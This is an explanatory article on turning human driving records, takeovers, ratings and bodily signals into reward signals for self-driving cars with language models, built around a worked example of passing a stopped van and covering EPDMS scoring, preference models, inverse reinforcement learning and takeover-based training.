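# Using language models to turn human driving data into reward signals for autonomous vehicles

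## Rewards, preferences and the models that read driving records

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions with a number, called the reward, and adjusting the system to earn higher rewards. A vehicle can learn to drive this way if someone supplies the reward. It is easy to score a collision but much harder to score a lane change that frightened the passenger without hitting anything, and nobody has yet written a formula that captures what people want from a driver. Researchers have therefore started to do part of this scoring with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also take images. The model converts a record of human driving, or of how people reacted to driving, into a label, a score or program code that training can use as a reward.

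On a street with one lane in each direction, a delivery van has stopped at the kerb with part of its body in the lane. To pass it, a car coming up behind has to move about a metre to the left, which puts its left wheels about 20 centimetres over the centre line, stay there for two or three seconds, and move back. There is no oncoming traffic. Most drivers would do this without hesitating, but it is surprisingly hard to write a reward that favours it.

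### What copying leaves out

The policy, the part of the vehicle's software that training changes, maps what the car senses to what it does next. Its output is usually a trajectory, a path with timing that covers the next 4 to 6 seconds. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen et al., 2025) uses a fixed set of trajectories, built by clustering recorded human driving, and its policy assigns a probability to each one. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel et al., 2026) starts from a model that produces a trajectory step by step, and samples 12 candidates from it. In both cases the policy is effectively a probability distribution over plans, and training shifts probability from some plans to others. Two plans matter in the van example: going round the van (Plan A), and staying in the lane, slowing down and waiting (Plan B).

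Imitation learning sets these probabilities by copying human drivers. Training raises the probability of whatever the driver did in each recorded scene. This achieves a lot because recordings are plentiful, but Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that even 30 million examples were not enough for complex situations. They had to alter the recorded driving so that the training data included collisions and driving off the road, and add penalties for those events. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports that adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards to imitation cut failures by over 38% on the most challenging scenarios.

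One problem is that a recording holds only one path per scene. If the driver went round a van, the log contains that path and no alternatives, even ones that might have been acceptable. Training then judges every other plan by its distance from the recorded path, which is a poor measure of quality. Suppose the driver left a metre between the car and the van. Plans that leave half a metre and a metre and a half are equally far from the recording, so a squared-error loss penalises them equally, though only the first risks hitting the van. Shang and colleagues make the same point about emergency braking, where a plan that runs ahead of the human's path may hit the car in front and one that lags behind tends to be safe, yet the loss penalises both equally. Xu and colleagues add that a model can become very good at predicting the next small movement and still fail to account for things that people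 care about over several seconds, such as yielding to a pedestrian or keeping a safe gap.

### The van under a published formula

The obvious alternative is to write the reward down. A widely used formula is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), in the version that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define for NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark that grades planned trajectories on recorded traffic scenes. They built it for grading, but scores of this family also serve as training signals: Shang and colleagues train their policy partly on its predecessor, PDMS. EPDMS multiplies a set of safety penalties by a weighted average of everything else:

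EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Every term runs from 0 to 1. The four multipliers cover at-fault collisions (NC), staying on drivable ground (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), and a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The terms in the bracket are time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort terms, one for a smooth continuation of the car's earlier motion (HC) and one for consistency between successive plans (EC). Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a reference planner could safely cover. Lane keeping is 0 if the car's centre stays more than 0.5 metres from the lane's centre line for more than 2 consecutive seconds, and 1 otherwise (Cao et al., 2025, *Supplementary Material*).

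In a hypothetical comparison, Plan A drives a metre off the centre line for two and a half seconds, so its lane-keeping score is 0, but it covers the full reference distance of 30 metres in four seconds. Plan B keeps to its lane and covers 21 metres, so its progress score is 0.7. Both plans do everything else right.

Plan A: (5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.875

Plan B: (5 + 3.5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.906

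Plan B, which waits behind the van, scores higher. A lane-keeping failure lowers the score by 2/16 and full progress adds 5/16, so one failure has the same effect as losing 40% of the progress. Plan B would score lower than Plan A only if it covered less than 18 metres. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case from NAVSIM in which a brief nudge to the left scores lower than a slower plan that stays in lane.

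The metric is working as designed. Cao and colleagues gave lane keeping a weight of 2 because they consider it harder to satisfy but less critical than the terms with weight 5. That is sensible, but it is also a judgement about what matters on the road, and the formula applies it to every street. The older PDMS has no lane-keeping term. Its average is (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12, where C is a single comfort term, and it puts Plan A ahead, 1.0 to 0.875, so adding a reasonable term reversed the ranking.

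The official EPDMS addresses this problem with a filter on each term. If the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene, the filter removes the penalty. Cao and colleagues had cases like the van in mind, and mention briefly entering the opposite lane to get round a static obstacle. The table compares the two plans under each version of the score.

| Scoring | Plan A (go round) | Plan B (wait) |
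|---|---|---|
| PDMS, no lane-keeping term | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| EPDMS, filter off | 0.875 | 0.906 |
| EPDMS, filter on, recorded driver went round | 1.000 | 0.906 |
| EPDMS, filter on, recorded driver waited | 0.875 | 0.906 |

The last two rows describe the same street, van and two plans, and differ only in who was driving on the day of the recording. If that driver was patient, or if the queue of oncoming traffic cleared a moment later, Plan A loses again.

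The filter also fails to excuse some violations that the human driver committed too. A car passing something wider than a van has to move its centre into the oncoming lane, where the driving-direction term applies. Covering between 2 and 6 metres against the traffic within one second halves the entire score, and covering 6 metres or more, which takes a speed of about 22 km/h, reduces it to zero. As the supplement defines it, the filter works only where the human's own sub-score is exactly 0, so if the human went round at 15 km/h and scored one half, plans that did the same would still be penalised. The filter can also excuse too much. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard and that the filter may hide important failures. For example, if the recorded driver ran a red light, the filter would excuse every plan that did the same.

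Published EPDMS scores also differ in whether the filter was on. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores from an earlier implementation, before the official leaderboard adopted the fix. Song and colleagues report that human drivers average only 0.90 and 0.87 for lane keeping on two sets of NAVSIM scenes. The filter would have removed the human drivers' own violations and raised both averages to 1, so these figures were almost certainly computed without it.

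### Learning a reward from comparisons

Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged and ask people which of two plans they prefer. Each answer gives a preference pair, meaning two trajectories for the same scene with one marked as better. Song and colleagues chose this format for their dataset because no widely accepted rubric exists for scoring a small lane offset around a stopped vehicle, and it is much easier to say which of two plans is better.

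To get from pairs back to a reward, most work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A plan that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2.2 has a 90% chance. So if nine people in ten would rather go round the van, Plan A's score is about 2.2 above Plan B's. A reward model is a neural network that learns to output these scores. For each pair, training adjusts the network to raise the score of the trajectory people chose and lower the score of the other, until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The network can then score trajectories that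 nobody has compared.

This model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in the van scene changes no prediction. Comparing plans within a scene therefore cannot show whether a good plan for passing a van deserves more or less reward than a good plan on an empty motorway. The model also treats disagreement as noise around one shared score. If half the population likes assertive driving and half dislikes it, the fitted difference is zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference.

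With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can adjust the policy. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*, take over the usual objective from work on language models. For a situation x and an action y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy under training gives to y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy gave it. The first term asks for reward. The second charges the policy for drifting from where it began, at a price β. Without that charge, training would push the policy towards whatever trajectory the reward model happens to overrate, and a reward model is least reliable on trajectories unlike those it learned from.

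The best policy under this objective can be calculated exactly by multiplying each plan's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose the starting policy goes round the van 20% of the time and waits 80% of the time, and the reward model scores going round 1 point higher than waiting. At β = 2, the probability of going round rises to only 29%. At β = 0.5 it reaches 65%, and at β = 0.1 it is practically 100%. The same human preferences can therefore produce quite different driving, depending on the β an engineer picks. A plan with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so if the starting policy learned only from drivers who waited, a reward for going round may have no effect.

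Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Other methods keep an explicit reward and use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. It then makes the above-average outputs more likely and the others less likely. Using the group's average removes the need for a second network to estimate the expected reward. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to a VLM that grades driving. It draws eight outputs at a time and gives each a reward of 1 if the resulting grades put two trajectories in the order that humans chose, and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are right, each of those gets an adjustment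 of about +1.3 and each of the rest about −0.8. If all eight are right, or all wrong, nothing changes. Dividing by the spread creates a problem in driving, because a group of plans that differ slightly in comfort produces adjustments as large as a group in which one plan hits a person. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner on rule-based rewards, modifies GRPO to preserve the absolute size of the reward so that safety keeps its priority.

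### Reading people or answering for them

All of this needs many labels, and human labeling is slow and expensive. Sun, Jin and colleagues point out that nobody can give preferences frame by frame while a car is driving. A language model can do this work instead, as an "interpreting model" that reads some input and produces the label, score or code. But that description covers two quite different activities, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up.

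In one approach, the model interprets human data, inferring a person's preferences from what they did or what happened to them. Sun, Jin and colleagues propose this for a driving simulator whose human participants wear sensors. If a participant's heart rate jumps during a manoeuvre, the language model records a negative preference for it, and if the participant handles the vehicle smoothly and confidently, it records a positive one. Their paper describes the framework and some early demonstrations but does not train a policy on such labels. In the van scene, the data might be a takeover, when a human driver takes control back from the automated system. If the car waits behind the van and the driver grabs the wheel and steers round it, the model would infer that the driver preferred Plan A. A spoken comment such as "why are we just sitting here?" would support the same inference.

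In the other, the model stands in for a human. Xu and colleagues show a VLM a wide camera view of the scene at five moments, one second apart, with top-down drawings of 12 candidate trajectories and a line of text giving the car's speed and route. The VLM picks the trajectory it judges best. It does this zero-shot, meaning it is prompted but not trained for the task. The paper describes the resulting pairs as a replacement for human annotation. In the van scene, the VLM has no human action or feeling to read, so if it chooses Plan A, it relies on whatever it learned about vans and centre lines in general training.

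The two differ in whether the model can produce a label without the human record. A model that interprets a heart-rate trace needs that trace, but the VLM in Xu's method can pick a trajectory without a driver.

The difference matters because the two can fail in different ways. A model that interprets evidence about a person can misread it. The driver who took over behind the van may have wanted to turn into a driveway, and the passenger's heart may have been racing because they had just remembered an exam. But there is a fact about what that person wanted, and in principle researchers can ask them. When a model stands in for a person, there is nobody to ask, so researchers can check its verdicts only by showing the same scenes to people and counting how often they agree with the model. That is a separate experiment, and it requires the human labour that the method was meant to save.

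Many systems do some of each, and their descriptions do not always make that clear. Song and colleagues describe their dataset as annotated with human preferences, which is accurate for the 1,166 test pairs, because the paper's main author judged every one. The team labelled the 4,564 training pairs automatically. For 2,626 of them, it assumed that the trajectory a human had driven was better, since the author had nearly always chosen it in test pairs of the same type. GPT-5 labelled the other 1,938, following instructions that the team distilled from the author's guideline. This is a defensible way to limit the author's workload, but a model trained on those labels learns partly from GPT-5's assessments of driving.

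Whatever the interpreting model's task, its output takes one of three forms. Preference pairs are the most common starting point. When Xu's VLM picks one trajectory out of 12, that choice yields 11 pairs, each comparing the chosen trajectory with one of the rejected ones. The pairs don't show how the rejected trajectories rank against each other, or whether the chosen one was excellent or merely the least bad.

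Scores fill that gap by giving each trajectory its own number. A VLM can produce the number directly, though Sun, Xie and colleagues argue that such models lack the spatial precision for fine safety judgements. *DriveJudge* instead uses a VLM to select the rules that apply to the scene, then uses ordinary code to measure the trajectory against those rules and average the results. If the VLM switches off lane keeping for the van, and the remaining terms keep their EPDMS weights, Plan A scores 14/14 and Plan B 12.5/14, or 1.0 against 0.89. This result resembles the human filter's, but the filter depends on what a particular driver did in that street, whereas the VLM selects rules based on training with human verdicts on other scenes. Where annotators had called a piece of driving reasonable and a rule had scored it badly, the training labels marked that rule as irrelevant.

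The model can also write the reward function itself as a short program, which is the form of output least tied to any one trajectory. It might work from a passenger's complaint about waiting behind parked vehicles. For the van, the program might cancel the lane-keeping penalty whenever a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear for the next 60 metres. An engineer can read that rule and dispute the 60-metre threshold, and the program can run millions of times in training without another call to the model. But the rule will also cancel the penalty when the stationary vehicle is a car waiting at a red light, unless someone has excluded that case.

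## What a record of human driving shows about what people want

A log of someone driving round the van contains positions, speeds and camera images, but not whether going round was the right thing to do. To infer a preference for Plan A from the log, a researcher or an interpreting model has to make assumptions about the driver, and these depend on the kind of record.

Records of ordinary driving are the most plentiful, but they require the most assumptions to interpret. Inferring what people value from what a driver did means assuming that the driver saw the scene correctly, had other options, did what they meant to do, and would stand by it afterwards. If any of these assumptions is false, the log can still help predict what drivers do, but it is no longer good evidence of what they want. Even if all four are true, the log shows only what one driver wanted, and drivers want different things.

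### Where the premises break

A car's laser scanner can detect a child's feet under a van when the van hides her from the driver. If the driver passes at 40 km/h, anyone reading the sensor log later will see a driver apparently willing to pass a child at that speed with a metre to spare. The log can also omit something the driver noticed. If a driver slows down because a pedestrian caught their eye or because they heard a siren, the log shows a car slowing for no visible reason.

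A driver's choice shows a preference only over the other options available. A driver who waits ten seconds behind a van may be patient, or may have faced a steady stream of oncoming cars, in which case the wait shows almost nothing about patience. Emergencies are the extreme case. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare road scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, point out that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an accident. A reward model trained on such a scene could wrongly learn that people don't mind leaving the road.

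Drivers also make mistakes, such as braking late because they were looking at a phone or misjudged a gap. Averaging over thousands of drivers largely removes random mistakes, but not the ones most drivers share. If a hedge hides a junction and nearly everyone brakes late for it, the average log will look as if drivers prefer to brake late there.

The last premise, that the driver would endorse the act, is the hardest to test, because an act can satisfy the other three and still fail it. For example, a driver who rolls through a stop sign may see the sign, be able to stop easily, and deliberately not stop, yet not endorse doing so.

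In October 2020 Tesla released software that did the same. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Seven conditions had to hold:

- the function was enabled in the car's settings
- the junction was an all-way stop
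- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- the car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either
- visibility on the approach was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. These conditions carefully describe when a sensible human might roll through, and they could be written as readable reward code.

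Tesla met the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function. NHTSA described the problem as passing through an all-way stop without first stopping, and made no exception for an empty junction. The motoring site The Drive noted that most US states require a full stop. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. The regulator's examples of unsafe driving at junctions included incomplete stops at stop signs.

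Tesla's report says its engineers designed the rolling stop, so the car didn't learn this bad habit from human data. But a policy that copies human drivers could learn it without anyone designing it. EPDMS would do little to prevent this, since it has a multiplier for traffic lights but none for stop signs.

A human rolling stop is also ambiguous evidence of the driver's values. The driver may think the rule is pointless at an empty junction, or may roll through out of habit. They may still want everyone else to stop, including a car that is driving them. The Tesla case provided better evidence of endorsement than any driving log, to the extent that owners chose the setting themselves, but the people on the other roads into the junction had not chosen it. Whether a car should stop at a stop sign depends partly on the law and on other people, so we can't settle it from a log of one driver's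 behaviour.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

Even if these problems disappeared and researchers knew exactly what a driver would do in every possible situation, they could not work out the driver's reward from that knowledge alone.

The attempt to do so is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that would produce it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to describe every reward under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that there are typically many, a problem they called degeneracy. The condition for a reward to fit is short. In lecture slides on the paper, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

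P(a₁)·V ≥ P(a)·V for every situation and every action a

where a₁ is the action the driver took and P(a)·V is the average future reward after taking action a. The driver's action has to lead to at least as much future reward as any other. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, since 0 ≥ 0, so a driver who cares about nothing at all is a valid explanation of any driving whatsoever.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Watching the same driver in more varied situations, such as on wider streets or behind vans that take longer to unload, removes some of the ambiguity, but only if the driver always acts optimally.

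Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward and a "planner", which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. Here are two explanations of the driver who goes round the van:

Going round is worth 1 and waiting 0, and the driver picks the higher. The driver goes round.

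Going round is worth 0 and waiting 1, and the driver picks the lower. The driver goes round.

The two drivers behave identically but want opposite things. The same construction works in any situation, so further observation can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, since the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour.

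The paper argues that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second one. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. Some bad explanations are even simpler than the truth. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that the driver wanted every late brake and every failure to notice a child. A realistic account, which separates the driver's values from a list of human weaknesses, takes a longer program. The paper admits that the argument has a weakness. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and nobody has a settled definition of a "reasonable"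 language. I'd be surprised, though, if any real project could solve the problem by choosing a different language.

 Choosing such a language would mean knowing the true explanation already.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no observation can supply. They add that people evidently share many of these, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

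Earlier work on IRL offers two replies to this ambiguity. The first is that the true reward may be unnecessary. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but still performs close to the expert's level, as measured by that unknown reward. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as seconds lost and metres driven over the centre line. If the car's average total on each feature matches the driver's, the two earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. This is a good answer for someone who wants a car that drives as well as a particular person. It doesn't guarantee that the car will drive any better, so a car that learns from a driver who rolls through stop signs may do the same.

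The other reply is to assume a particular planner. In maximum entropy IRL, people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to e raised to its value, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to many. A reward of zero would then make going round and waiting equally likely, so a driver who goes round nine times in ten rules it out. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call one version of this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The method is weak in cases like the hidden junction because it treats mistakes as noise, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inference. Evans and colleagues instead build specific biases into the planner, such as looking only a few steps ahead, and infer them together with the preferences,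 but this helps only with biases the researcher has thought to include.

Inferring what drivers want from what they do requires an assumption about how they turn goals into actions, which an assumed planner supplies. When a language model is used to interpret driving logs, much of that assumption comes from the model. If it attributes late braking to distraction rather than choice, it is relying on ideas about people learned from text. Those ideas are probably more realistic than assuming that drivers act optimally apart from random noise. But they also mean that a label based on human data partly reflects the model's own assumptions, and we can't tell how much from the log alone.

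### What a takeover adds

A takeover is more informative than ordinary driving because the driver rejected a specific alternative, which was to let the car carry on. It is evidence that the driver preferred to drive at that moment. It doesn't show which part of the car's behaviour they objected to, whether the danger was real, or whether their own correction was any good. The absence of a takeover shows even less, since people put up with a lot of driving they dislike.

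*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these problems, though it uses no language model. Its data come from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, whose drivers and safety testers supervised the system and took over when necessary. The data saved for each takeover cover the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Before filtering, about 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. Filtering left 11,162 takeover segments.

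The simplest way to use this data is to train a policy to copy what happened. Ren and colleagues give two reasons why that goes wrong. Drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan was fine, and copying them discourages a good manoeuvre. They also tend to take over late. Suppose a car is heading for a pedestrian, and the driver takes over and brakes after four seconds. A six-second recording contains four seconds of driving towards the pedestrian and two seconds of braking, so a policy that copies it learns to wait four seconds before braking.

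They address this by moving the correction earlier. To shift it by two seconds, they delete the first two seconds of the recorded path, slide the rest back to the car's current position, and fill in the end from later in the log. Braking now starts after two seconds. They make five versions, shifted by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Each is only a proposal, because the road and the other road users stay where they were. A right turn moved two seconds earlier may go over the kerb, and in two of the paper's four illustrated cases some shifted paths do leave the drivable area. If a shifted path's starting speed differs from the car's actual speed by more than 5 m/s, or its starting heading differs from the car's by more than 30 degrees, the team replaces it with a random variation of the recorded path.

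To these they add the deployed model's own 32 plans and three randomly distorted copies of each, in case the car was right all along. With the recorded path, that makes 134 candidates per scene. A separate neural network, the scorer, then gives each candidate a number. It learns from two signals. In normal driving, and after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to what the human or the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover that signal gets a tenth of its usual weight, and a second one pushes the other way, with the loss

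log(1 + e^(s(recorded) − s(alternatives)))

where s(alternatives) is a kind of average over the other candidates' scores. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the recorded path as the loser and the alternatives, taken together, as the winner. It is a modest reading of a takeover. It assumes that what happened was worse than a typical alternative, and makes no claim about which alternative the driver wanted. It does assume this for every takeover, though, including the needless ones.

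As a second safeguard, the team replaces a recorded path as the training target only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate beats it by more than 0.1. This happened in about 34% of cases. They then retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects trajectories.

For the test, the team rebuilt held-out takeover scenes in a simulation that renders what the car's cameras and laser scanners would record as it moves. The table gives success rates for 587 scenarios and for the "bypass" group, in which the car must pass an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic. The percentages imply that this group had 49 scenarios.

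| Method | All scenarios | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% | 40.82% |
| Direct imitation of the takeover logs | 75.30% | 38.78% |
| Adjusting targets with fixed costs and constraints | 71.89% | 40.82% |
| Training the planner directly on the scorer | 77.34% | 36.73% |
| Ren and colleagues' full method | 81.60% | 51.02% |

The full method succeeded in 37 more scenarios than direct imitation and 63 more than the deployed model. In the bypass group, which is most similar to the van case, direct imitation of human takeovers succeeded in 19 scenarios, the deployed model in 20, and the full method in 25. The full method still failed in about half of the scenarios in this group.

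Treating the human's behaviour in a takeover as the preferred option worked less well than treating it as a sign that something had gone wrong. When the team trained the scorer on pairs that marked the recorded takeover path as the better one, the success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for the full method on the same cases. The size of the gain depends on the settings. With one shifted correction instead of five, the success rate was 75.25%, about the same as for direct imitation.

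The results are also better evidence about safety than about what drivers want. Other traffic in the simulation follows its recorded path and doesn't react to the car. The automated checks that define success cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. Over a third of the original takeovers concerned navigation, yet a car that misses its turn without hitting anything could apparently pass these checks. Nobody measured whether drivers took over less often afterwards.

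### Takeovers without people

Two related studies use "takeover" for events that involve no human. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the expert that takes over is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drives in the CARLA simulator with direct access to the true position of everything around it. PDM-Lite runs in the background while the policy drives. If it predicts a collision, or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set threshold, it takes control for two seconds. The training then treats the program's action as preferred and the policy's as rejected.

 

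When the expert is a rule-based program, most of the premises hold by construction, because the program has perfect information about the scene and follows its rules exactly. The endorsement premise does not apply, because there is nobody to ask, and the "preference" only records where two pieces of software disagreed. A steering difference can trigger a takeover even when both actions were acceptable. The expert completes about 83% of the benchmark's routes on time and without violations, and a manual check removed takeovers in which it crashed or got stuck.

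This works as a training method. Liu and colleagues alternated imitation of the expert with a variant of DPO over several rounds, and the share of routes completed without violations rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. After one round, imitation alone reached 29.82%, preference training alone 33.18%, and the two together 34.88%. Such pairs suit an expert that intervenes on time. Ren and colleagues got a weaker result from a similar pairing, which suggests that the pairs suit human drivers who intervene late less well, although they tested an adaptation of *TakeAD* and not the original method.

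*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds language to the same set-up, which makes it look much more like a language model interpreting human data. The policy contains a small language model that writes a short instruction with a reason before the policy drives, and training it requires examples of good instructions. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, also provides these, as sentences derived from its internal logic. The team then rewrites each sentence according to what triggered the takeover: a failure to slow behind another vehicle, a predicted collision, or being stuck in traffic. In the collision case, an instruction to decelerate and stay behind something becomes an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The paper does not say that a language model wrote either version, and the process uses no human remarks.

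The most useful idea is to apply the rewritten sentences to the second before the takeover as well. No expert action exists for that second, so the policy learns only the sentences it should have produced. In the first round of training, this raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. Rewriting the sentences without applying them to the earlier second had little effect, with a driving score of 86.73 against 86.22 and a slightly lower success rate. After three rounds of the full method, which also includes reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes, the success rate had risen from 64.84% to 73.73%. Gao and colleagues suspect that later rounds brought smaller gains because the expert knows things that the policy's front camera can't show.

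### What ratings add

Asking people to rate driving directly avoids several of these difficulties. Raters see alternatives on a screen, have time to think, and deliberately give an opinion. Waymo's dataset, the main public example, contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because they show rare events such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control.

A rater first watches the whole segment, picks the moment when the critical event becomes visible, and writes a brief note explaining the choice. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The rater chooses three, at least one of which must be appropriate, and scores each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts at 10 and loses 2 points for a violation of safety, legality or reaction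 time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults combine.

Humans give these scores, but the rubric already settles some of the questions their judgements might have answered. A trajectory that rolls through an empty all-way stop loses 2 points for illegality, whatever the rater thinks of the rule. None of the five criteria covers whether a passenger would have felt comfortable. Raters can also move through the recording to see how each trajectory would have fitted with what other road users did next. That removes the problem of the unseen child but introduces hindsight. If a trajectory slows for a pedestrian who might step out, a rater who knows that she didn't could judge the braking unnecessary.

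Three scores per scene aren't enough to train or grade a policy, because the policy will produce a fourth trajectory. The rater feedback score (RFS) extends the ratings to new trajectories by distance. Around each rated trajectory it draws a rectangle, the trust region, at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the region extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks, down to half that size. A new trajectory inside the region gets the rater's full score s. Outside it, the score is

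s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated trajectory divided by the size of the region, taken in whichever direction gives the larger value. The RFS takes the best result over the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, averages the two, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

In the van scene, suppose raters gave 10 to a path that goes round the van at 8 m/s and leaves a metre of space. At that speed, the region at 3 seconds extends 0.84 metres to each side. A plan that is 1.27 metres too far left at that point has d = 1.5 and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If the plan is back on the rated path at 5 seconds, and the other two rated paths are far away, its RFS is the average of 3.2 and 10, or 6.6.

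A plan that passes 80 centimetres closer to the van than the rated path leaves a gap of 20 centimetres. Most people would find that alarming, yet the plan scores 10 because it is still inside the region. The RFS is much better than distance from a single recording, since it allows for several good plans and for some nearby plans being bad. But within the region it has the same flaw, because the score doesn't depend on which side the van is on.

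The minimum score of 4 hides differences among low-scoring plans. A plan that matches a trajectory rated 1 gets a 4, and so does a sensible plan that resembles no rated trajectory. Xu, Lin and colleagues checked the score by improving a baseline model in three steps: training on rare scenes, adding cameras, and sampling several plans instead of one. The RFS rose each time, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall, so the score rises with changes that engineers expect to help. The paper doesn't report a more direct check, which would be to have raters score the new trajectories and compare their ratings with the RFS.

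### What comments add

Among these records, only comments can include a reason. A driver who says "I was turning into my driveway" explains a takeover that trajectory data could not. The only human remarks in the takeover and rating studies above are the Waymo raters' notes, in which the raters explain why they picked a moment, not why they liked a trajectory.

Passengers' comments leave out different information than driving logs do. If a passenger says "too close" three seconds after passing a parked van, they may mean the van, a cyclist on the other side, or the car in front. Bodily signals are better timed but don't identify what the passenger is reacting to. Passengers also rarely say how much something mattered or how widely their comment should apply. "Don't wait behind parked vans" could apply to this street, every street, or only mornings when the speaker is late for work. People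 can also be wrong about their own reasons, and they comment more readily on what annoyed them than on a drive that went well. A model has to account for all of this when it turns a comment into a reward, and the speaker's words don't show which parts of its interpretation are guesses.

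## Translating a driver's bodily reactions into approval and disapproval

Sensors can record the involuntary reactions of a passenger's heart, skin and breathing for a whole journey, whereas comments are available only when somebody decides to speak. Researchers therefore tried to build rewards from these reactions before language models could help. *Visceral Machines* (2018) combined an ordinary task reward with a penalty learned from people's physiological stress responses in a driving task. People often become nervous before an accident, so their stress responses can provide a warning before the crash, while a penalty for the crash itself comes too late.

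Sun and colleagues at Rutgers University proposed in 2024 that a language model should translate a driver's bodily reactions into approval and disapproval. Their proposal is an early explicit statement of the idea, and it shows how much such a system would have to get right.

### The Rutgers proposal

Volunteers enter the CARLA driving simulator as drivers, with a steering wheel and pedals, or as pedestrians. They share the road with the car being trained but don't control it. The simulator logs steering, braking and speed about 60 times a second. A wristband records heart rate once a second and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, four times a second. An eye tracker records gaze 125 times a second, and a camera films the volunteers' reactions. The language model turns these records into preferences for the usual training objective.

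In their version of the formula, the situation x is all the sensor data, including the volunteers' bodily signals and the simulated camera and laser-scanner readings, and y is the automated car's action.

Putting the bodily signals in x creates two problems. The policy chooses y based on x, so taken literally, the finished car would need someone's heart rate before it could choose an action. A bodily reaction also comes after the action that caused it. If a lane change makes someone's heart race, the higher reading appears in the input for the next action, where the formula treats it as part of the situation rather than as a judgment of the lane change. The paper doesn't explain how the language model's preferences would get into the reward r(x, y). It gives no prompt, label format or procedure for training the reward model.

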